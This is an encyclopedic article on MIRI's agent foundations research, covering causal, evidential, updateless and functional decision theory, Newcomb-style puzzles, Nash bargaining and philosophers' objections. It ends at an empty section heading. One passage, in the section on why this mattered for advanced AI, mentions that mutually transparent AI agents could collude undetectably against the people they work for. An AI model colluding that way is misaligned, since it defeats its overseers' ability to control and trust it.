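# MIRI's 2024 closure of its agent foundations team and what became of its decision theory and bargaining research

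## Decision theory, bargaining and MIRI's agent foundations research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from artificial intelligence smarter than people. From 2013 until 2024, when it closed the team responsible, it ran a research programme in agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal reasoning agent is and when people could trust one. Much of this work drew on two older subjects, decision theory and bargaining theory. Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. Bargaining theory is the study of how two parties who could both gain from a deal will, or should, divide the gain.

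Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By its own account, the institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share human values was a separate problem, and the institute began working on it. In 2013 it took its present name, cut back its public outreach and moved its research towards what it then called "Friendly AI math". MIRI (2013) gave largely practical reasons for the change in research. Few people could do good strategic research on AI risk, but any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem, whether or not they shared the institute's worries. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 for four to eight people.

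### What the programme was for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a technical agenda by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, set out the programme's aims and compared the field with chess before computers. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess as a search through a tree of all possible continuations. No machine can build the whole tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to say why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine. They chose problems that they could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, and that people could not safely hand over to the AI systems themselves.

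The standard theories of rational action did not supply this, because they put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the programme's open problems, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot store a full model of it. That world may contain copies of her, or others who predict her. She can also alter herself or build a successor, and she has to know whether the result will share her goals.

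An agent in Emmy's position can get even trivial choices wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10 and can read its own source code. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. One statement it might prove is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". A proof of this statement would make the program take the $5, and the statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about self-reference, if a formal system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has no sound way to reason about what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do.

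An agent cannot check in advance everything a smarter successor would do, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general terms. Soares and Fallenstein found that Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle to this trust. A formal reasoner cannot, without contradiction, argue that a system like itself is sound on the grounds that its own reasoning is sound.

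### Causal and evidential decision theory

MIRI's researchers joined a debate among philosophers over what "would happen" if an agent performed a given act. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a rational agent maximises expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. They disagree about how to interpret "if the agent performs the act".

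Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by the conditional probability of each outcome, meaning how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent has acted this way. The best act is the one that would be the best news. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act brings about and holds everything else fixed. The two theories usually recommend the same act. For example, studying for an exam both helps to cause a pass and is evidence of one.

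The two recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

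| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT takes one box because it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the probability drops to 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

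An agent following CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the probability p that the million is in the box. Taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

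Defenders of CDT deny that this outcome counts against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrational people. In their view, a sensible person might prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but the act itself is still a mistake when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and consider the test fair because their predictor rewards agents for what they will do, regardless of how they decide. They also point out that an agent following CDT would gladly bind itself to take one box if offered the chance before the prediction, and they argue that a theory its own followers want to abandon is a poor candidate for the right one.

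EDT also gives bad advice, as in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining has no effect on whether they have it. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one, and they proposed functional decision theory (FDT).

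### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The conflict in Newcomb's problem also arises without a predictor, in a setting that software makes easy to arrange. Two exact copies of an agent are in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

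Under CDT, each copy reasons that it cannot affect the other's choice and that defecting pays $1,000 more either way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Under EDT, both cooperate, because each copy is certain that the other will choose as it does and so compares only $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem, even when the likeness between the players is quite weak. Suppose the other prisoner matches the agent's choice with probability q. Under EDT, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is therefore worth more once q exceeds 0.5005, just above chance. Lewis still favored CDT, and held that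 defecting is rational however alike the players are.

Soares and Fallenstein thought the copies were right, and that standard causal reasoning gets this case wrong because it ignores the logical connection between two runs of the same program. But they had no good account of that connection, for example when the other agent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or matches only 98% of the time.

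### Priors, updating and policies

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it observes anything. Updating means revising those probabilities based on what it observes. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one with heads on both sides. The prior for the two-headed coin is 1/2. After one toss lands heads, the updated probability is 2/3, because the two-headed coin was twice as likely to give that result.

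A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. An agent can choose a whole policy in advance, using its prior, or it can wait for an observation, update on it, and then choose the best single action. The two methods agree in many problems, but they differ when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, illustrates this with an example. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 if she takes revenge. Bob is certain to steal if her policy is to forgive, but there is only a 1% chance that he steals if her policy is to take revenge. Judged from the prior, her expected loss is 10 if she forgives and 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 if she takes revenge, so revenge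 is the better policy. Now suppose that Bob has stolen. If Alice updates on the theft, she sees that revenge would lose her another 50 and recover nothing, so her best act is to let it go. But if she always chooses this way, her threat won't work, because Bob can foresee that she will back down.

Standard game theory evaluates threats from the updated Alice's point of view and rules out those she would not want to carry out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described on LessWrong in 2009, instead has the agent follow the policy that looked best from the prior.

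### Dividing a gain

Threats matter most when two parties have something to divide. Economists describe such a bargaining problem with a set of possible agreements, each giving a payoff to both parties, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Many agreements can meet this condition. When two people split 100, for example, every split that uses the whole 100 is Pareto optimal, including one that gives everything to one person.

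In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash showed that a few plausible conditions single out the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This agreement is called the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose two parties are splitting 100, and the first has an outside option worth 20 while the second has none. If the first party receives x, it gains x − 20 and the second gains 100 − x. The product of their gains, (x − 20)(100 − x), equals −x² + 120x − 2000, which is largest at x = 60. Each party then gains 40 and the product is 1,600, compared with 1,500 at x = 50 or x = 70. In effect, the first party receives its 20 and the two split the remaining 80 equally.

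The parties gain equally in this case because payoffs move between them one for one. Gains are unequal in Nash's example, where Bill and Jack have no money and must barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of gains than 60.

Demuynck's university lecture notes, *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), state the conditions as four axioms. The outcome is Pareto optimal. If the problem is symmetric, both parties get the same payoff. Measuring one party's payoff on a different scale doesn't change which agreement is chosen. And if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it. The proof rescales the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Every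 possible agreement then lies inside the triangle where the two payoffs add up to 2 or less. That triangle is symmetric, so the first two axioms pick (1, 1) from it, and the last axiom implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original, smaller set. Demuynck calls the last axiom controversial, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built a rival solution by replacing it. In the 20-and-100 case, their solution also gives 60.

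The outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point, which a party can try to move. Nash's 1950 paper assumed that neither side could hurt the other without the other's consent. If the first party can instead credibly threaten to lower the second party's payoff by 20 if talks fail, the product becomes (x − 20)(120 − x), and the first party's share rises from 60 to 70, though it never carries out the threat. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases in which threats play a role.

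### Why this mattered for advanced AI

People can only guess at each other's intentions, and their promises and threats are hard to verify, but programs may be able to read each other's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that game theorists developed their standard concepts without such openness in mind. Openness can help programs cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are not identical, because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof therefore exists. No opponent can cheat them, provided that the arithmetic they reason in proves only truths. However, Levine (2026), in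 *Math for AI safety*, warns that agents transparent to one another could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect. Agents that can simulate each other may also gain new ways to threaten, a finding of Kovarik and colleagues that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites. Bob could foresee Alice backing down, but a program whose code visibly commits it to revenge does not have that problem, and neither does the bargainer who wants 70 instead of 60.

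## Functional and updateless decision theory before 2024

Updateless and functional decision theory both came out of online discussions in 2009. Yudkowsky had for some time been referring to a "timeless decision theory" that he had not written up. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did not work for MIRI, did not expect to read it soon, so he pieced together a substitute from ideas on LessWrong and some of his own. He posted this theory, which became UDT, that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Six days later Yudkowsky outlined his own theory, the predecessor of FDT, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its core idea was that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running.

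### Dai's proposal

Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which can read its own source code. S receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The choice of Y affects how any program that calls S with input X runs, and also affects programs that use a different routine with the same outputs as S. Dai treated the physical universe as a program that contains S, so the choice of Y also has physical consequences.

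Since the AI may not know which program describes its world, S carries a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. For each possible output Y, it estimates how likely each combination of runs would be if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility:

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

E1 is one way P1 might run, E2 is one way P2 might run, P_Y is the probability of the combination if the output is Y, and U is the combination's utility.

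This procedure never removes a candidate world when an observation rules it out. In ordinary cases it still gives the same results as updating, as Dai showed with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns the best average score by stating accurate probabilities. Its best first answer is 1/2. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, because four of the remaining nine are red. S gets to 4/9 without removing the orders of drawing that begin with white, because its answer to "the first ball was red" affects only the orders that begin with red.

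The calculation requires estimates of what would follow from each output S might return, but S is a fixed program that returns only one output on a given input. Dai could not specify how to make these estimates, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that produced them and called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Translating what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs was another open problem.

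### Counterfactual mugging

UDT and updating recommend different acts when an agent's response to one observation affects worlds in which it observes something else. Vladimir Nesov had posted an example earlier that year in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

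An agent that updates on the toss sees that paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so a UDT agent pays. Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. If its predictions are right with probability q, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000. Paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

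Agents following CDT or EDT refuse to pay, although both would have agreed to if asked early enough. They could then have bound themselves by contract, but in Nesov's story the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. For CDT, the timing matters even before the toss. According to LessWrong's page on UDT, a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing once Omega has scanned it, because a commitment can't change a past scan. The page gives one exception, where an agent that thinks it might itself be the simulation in Omega's prediction could have an ordinary causal reason to pay.

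In a postscript, Nesov made the problem harder by adding that the coin might be deterministic, so that it would land tails in almost every branch of reality, and that the agent will never meet Omega again. Almost no version of the agent then receives the $10,000, so the argument for paying depends entirely on how things looked before the agent knew about the toss.

### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original procedure chooses an output only for the observation the agent has received. In February 2010 he found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

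Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 would do if copy 1 picked A. If it assumes that copy 2 would make the same choice, because they run the same code, then both A and B look worthless. If it assumes instead that copy 2 would make the opposite choice, both options look worth $10, and copy 1 has no reason to prefer either. It needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 follows the same rule, so both pick A and get nothing.

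In the revised theory, UDT 1.1, each copy compares complete policies before it takes its number into account:

| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $20 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $20 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies break it with the same rule and arrive at the same policy, say "A if 1, B if 2". Each then reads its number and takes the action the policy assigns. This works because the copies share their code. Two differently written programs might list the tied policies in different orders and fail to coordinate.

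McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised rule as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes the expected utility EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, f*, without using its input. When it receives input X, it returns f*(X).

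The original UDT can fail even without a tie. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the opposite result chooses differently. Under the original UDT, an agent that strongly expects its simulated self to take $10 will also take $10. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares policies instead, so it takes $20 however the coin lands.

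### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares built FDT by changing one part of CDT. They used a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a graph shows which variables influence which others. Pearl's operation "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of CDT, the agent applies "do" to its physical act:

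CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Their equation (4), which defines FDT, has the agent apply it to the output of its decision procedure:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. In FDT it covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical facts.
- G is the graph of what depends on what. In FDT it includes logical dependence, such as the dependence of two calculators on the same sum.
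- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is an available action, and argmaxₐ picks the action for which the rest of the expression is highest.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition in the brackets.
- FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), with underlining, is a variable inside the agent's model. It stands for whatever the agent's decision procedure outputs when it runs on P, G and x.

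The definition refers to itself, but it is not viciously circular, because the agent needs a variable for its own output without having to know the variable's value beforehand. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the decision variable to both the agent's act and the predictor's prediction. Setting the variable to "take one box" therefore makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and setting it to "take both" makes it 1% likely. The two options have the same expected values as under EDT, so the agent takes one box. The agent may already be nearly certain that the box is full, but it still leaves the extra $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes it has to suppose that its decision procedure gives a different output, and the predictor would then probably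 have left the box empty.

FDT and EDT agree here but differ on the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares considered that problem badly confused, because it requires agents who don't know their own desires, and preferred a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. When the letter arrives, an owner following EDT pays, because paying is then proof that there are no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If their probability is p, an owner who would pay loses p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, and one who would refuse loses p × $1,000,000. In the FDT graph, the decision affects whether the letter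 arrives but not whether there are termites, so an owner following FDT refuses.

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. The CDT formula conditions on the observation (OBS = x). In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets, so a new observation changes which output the agent is choosing but not the probabilities. The difference is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When both are full, a CDT or EDT agent takes both because it can see the money. An FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "both boxes full". Leaving the $1,000 is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the last term covers the case in which the predictor errs and the agent takes both boxes after seeing one empty.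 Taking both is worth $11,000, as in the original problem, so the agent leaves the $1,000.

### How the two theories differ

Under Equation (4), the agent still chooses one action at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in a footnote that they preferred a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy and then applies it to the input it has received. They left this version out for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, the distinction matters only in problems with several agents. Dai's problem with two numbered copies is one of these. An agent that chooses only its output for the input "1" needs to know what it would output for "2", and it runs into the difficulty that led Dai to revise UDT.

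The policy version of FDT is close to UDT 1.1. In both, the agent picks a whole policy from the prior and sticks to it. They differ in how the agent works out what would follow from a policy. FDT uses Pearl's surgery on a graph, which makes it similar to CDT, while UDT is closer to EDT because the agent conditions on its own output as it would on evidence. In a comment quoted on LessWrong's page, Soares recalled that Dai did not endorse the graphs and preferred to wait for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that some supporters of FDT hoped for the same thing, but nobody had defined probabilities conditional on a false logical statement.

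Without such a definition, Yudkowsky and Soares had to assume the graph. Equation (4) takes the graph, G, as an input, and G has to show how changing the output of a mathematical function would change everything else. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but there was no equivalent for logical dependence, and they did not know whether anyone could construct one satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They called this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

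FDT faces a difficulty because a function's output is a matter of logic. If a decision procedure returns "one box" on some input, then no possible world exists in which the same procedure returns "both boxes" on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals anything but 7336. FDT therefore requires agents to reason about what would follow from something impossible, using conditionals that philosophers call counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the obstacle was technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to think through what follows. An FDT agent would also need only a narrow range of counterpossibles, about its own output. These are reasons to expect that a method exists, but they do not provide one, and in the paper's examples Yudkowsky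 and Soares draw the graph themselves. In 2026 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, reopened the question of whether FDT is well defined.

### Objections from philosophers

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the FDT paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

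Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz considers this insane, since the blackmail has already happened and the agent can no longer avoid it. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so an FDT agent might end up in this position. He also stipulates that the agent will never face a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal.

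FDT recommends paying in some such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop the release of a secret, which would otherwise cost the agent $1,000,000. An agent who always pays loses $1,000, while one who never pays loses, on average, $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the blackmailer targets it by mistake. The agent should therefore refuse if that probability is below 0.1% and pay if it is higher. With Schwarz's price of $1 and the same cost of ruin, the threshold would be one in a million. Below that threshold, the FDT agent accepts ruin to save a dollar, so Schwarz's objection still applies. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

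Schwarz also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's repeated claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, agents known to follow FDT may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. Schwarz agrees that the lifetime comparison is sensible for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. Even then, which agents do better depends on the environment, since someone might single out FDT agents for punishment.

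Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, because the outcome depends on how the agent reasons. They had no formal definition of fairness, and gave an example of why one is hard to find. In it, someone punishes everybody who acts the same way as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on actions, but an FDT agent always loses. Schwarz adds that a supporter of CDT could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't control.

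Another of his cases involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable if he follows FDT, whereas if he follows CDT, he reasons that his own birth is settled, has no children and lives better.

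In the comments on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT replied that cases like these are contradictory if the predictions are perfect, and rare if they are not. A perfectly predictable FDT agent who would refuse never gets blackmailed. In the case of the father, if every generation reasons this way, the first ancestor, who has no father whose choice is at stake, has no children, so the rest of the family never exists. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictions throughout, and that in the case of the father he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. He proposed judging a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. The main disagreement is over whether the way an agent came to face a problem counts. If it does, FDT has the advantage in the blackmail case; otherwise CDT does.

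Schwarz also suggested getting the benefits of FDT by changing what agents want. A CDT agent too proud to give in, even if refusing ruins it, is rarely blackmailed. One that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier than people to copy and predict.

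### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which the philosopher William MacAskill posted on LessWrong in 2019, contains the best-known counterexample to the theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she had simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent can see the bomb and has a note from the predictor explaining all this. Nobody else is alive in the universe, and no one will ever predict the agent again.

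Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays $100 to take the right-hand box and lives, while under FDT it takes the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. Judged from the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box kills the agent only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Even if the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, the expected cost of that policy is a trillionth of a dollar, whereas a policy of taking the right-hand box always costs $100.

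MacAskill's principle is that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one with the best result, and FDT violates it here. Defenders reply that the story starts with an event that almost never happens to an agent with this policy, and that anyone choosing a policy before the prediction would choose the left-hand box. Yudkowsky and Soares had already made a similar argument about the transparent boxes, where 99 in 100 agents inclined to take both find one of them empty. A LessWrong user called dxu offered another defence of FDT, which a reader put to Schwarz in 2020. It holds that someone who seems to be facing a blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, inside someone's prediction, and that the agent's choice affects whether they are real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him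 merely hypothetical.

If predictors like this one exist, the arithmetic is a good reason to build an agent that would take the left-hand box. It does not show that an agent facing the bomb would be rational to take it, unless one already accepts that the best policy determines the best act. MacAskill rejects that premise, which all the defenders' calculations assume.

Two of his other objections do not depend on intuitions about extreme cases. In one, a predictor relies on a crude statistical regularity, such as people from one country tending to take one box and people from another tending to take both. This prediction doesn't involve running anyone's decision procedure, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. If the predictor's method gradually becomes more detailed, at some point it counts as running the agent's procedure, and FDT recommends taking one box instead. MacAskill found it implausible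 that such a small change should matter so much. The other objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. If a calculator displays every answer with a minus sign, it could be computing a different function from an ordinary calculator, or the same function in a different notation. Constructing the FDT graph requires an answer, because the answer determines whether the two calculators depend on the same thing.

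### Reasoning from the impossible

FDT did reach a leading philosophy journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), in which the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares defended it using an old puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen a city based on a reliable prediction of where he will be. In the 2017 paper's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent sees that Death will be waiting in whichever city it chooses, so it stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed whatever it does, so the more it expects to choose one city, the better the other looks. Levinstein and Soares conceded that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed.

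Schwarz had described what could go wrong without an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If that holds for an agent's suppositions too, then falsely supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. The same problem arises for Demski and Garrabrant's program, which chooses between $5 and $10. Schwarz also doubted that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent under an impossible supposition, since the agent would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it. And if an agent supposes a different output for one problem, it has to know whether its outputs for other problems also change. If they do, it might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

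In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that FDT's problem with impossible suppositions is narrower than it looks and can be solved. He points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" can mean a specific algorithm or whichever algorithm the agent runs. Suppose the winning lottery number is 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because another number could have won. Similarly, an agent can suppose that its algorithm, whichever one that is, outputs "one box". This supposition is possible because the agent could have run a different algorithm that does so. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

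The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that it would be running the same function even if the output were different, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Hardly any human meets it, because people don't know what algorithm they follow, but an AI system that can read its own source code might. Yudkowsky and Soares were interested in such systems from the start, so the easier reading is least available where they most wanted to apply FDT.

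For those agents, Kocurek offers a coherent way to reason about the impossible. When people suppose that a logical truth is false, they can be understood as temporarily reinterpreting the words or symbols in it. An agent may then accept "A and not A" in its own reinterpreted language, while a theorist describes the agent's probabilities in ordinary logic without contradiction, which answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. To judge a counterpossible, the agent checks whether the conclusion is true in reinterpretations that make the supposition true. But the range of possible reinterpretations is vast, and Kocurek acknowledges that this is not a complete theory. Kocurek also suggests that AI systems might learn by trial which graphs or interpretations serve them best. As of this proposal, FDT still had no general method for producing the graph in equation (4).

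### When the prior is bad

UDT has a further problem that even a perfect account of logical dependence would not solve. It chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, so its choice is only as good as that prior. Readers of Nesov's post noticed this early on, and one of them invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of a world with No-mega, and 1 − p that of a world with Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33.

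Another reader objected that No-mega is hardly worth considering once Omega has appeared. This is correct for an agent that updates, but a third reader pointed out that a UDT agent isn't supposed to update. Suppose its prior gives No-mega's world a probability of 0.4, for no good reason, and that No-mega pays according to what the agent would do in Omega's world, whatever it had seen there. Under that prior, refusing is worth $4,000 and paying is worth $2,970. Suppose also that the agent in fact lives in Omega's world, meets Omega every day for years, and finds overwhelming evidence that No-mega does not exist. It still refuses every time, because it still weights the gain in No-mega's world by the original 0.4.

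The agent does take in observations, and in Dai's urn it responds to each draw as an updating agent would, because its answer after a red ball matters only in worlds where it has seen a red ball. Learning fails when an act also affects worlds that the agent's evidence has ruled out, since those worlds keep the weight they had at the start. Later evidence cannot correct that weight if it was wrong.

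The problem is worse for mathematical facts, because an agent has to assign its first probabilities to them before it has done much thinking, and many of those probabilities will be poor. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that started with even odds will pay after calculating that the digit is odd, although there is no possible world in which it is even. If the agent may use what it has calculated, someone has to decide how much calculation it should do before fixing its policy. More calculation can improve a bad prior, but too much gives up the advantages of committing early. The same tension drives commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself before it learns what the others have done. Open-minded updatelessness, a proposal from 2023, would let an agent revise some of its starting probabilities without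 updating on everything it sees.

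## Logical time, commitment races and bargaining before the closure

Choosing a policy from the prior is harder when the other party is doing the same, because each side's best policy then depends on a prediction of the other's. Agents that can read or simulate each other usually face this problem when they bargain. Yudkowsky, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worked on parts of it at MIRI, but the institute never had a unified research programme on it. People outside MIRI did much of the other work, mostly in blog posts and the comments under them.

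### A rule for unfair offers

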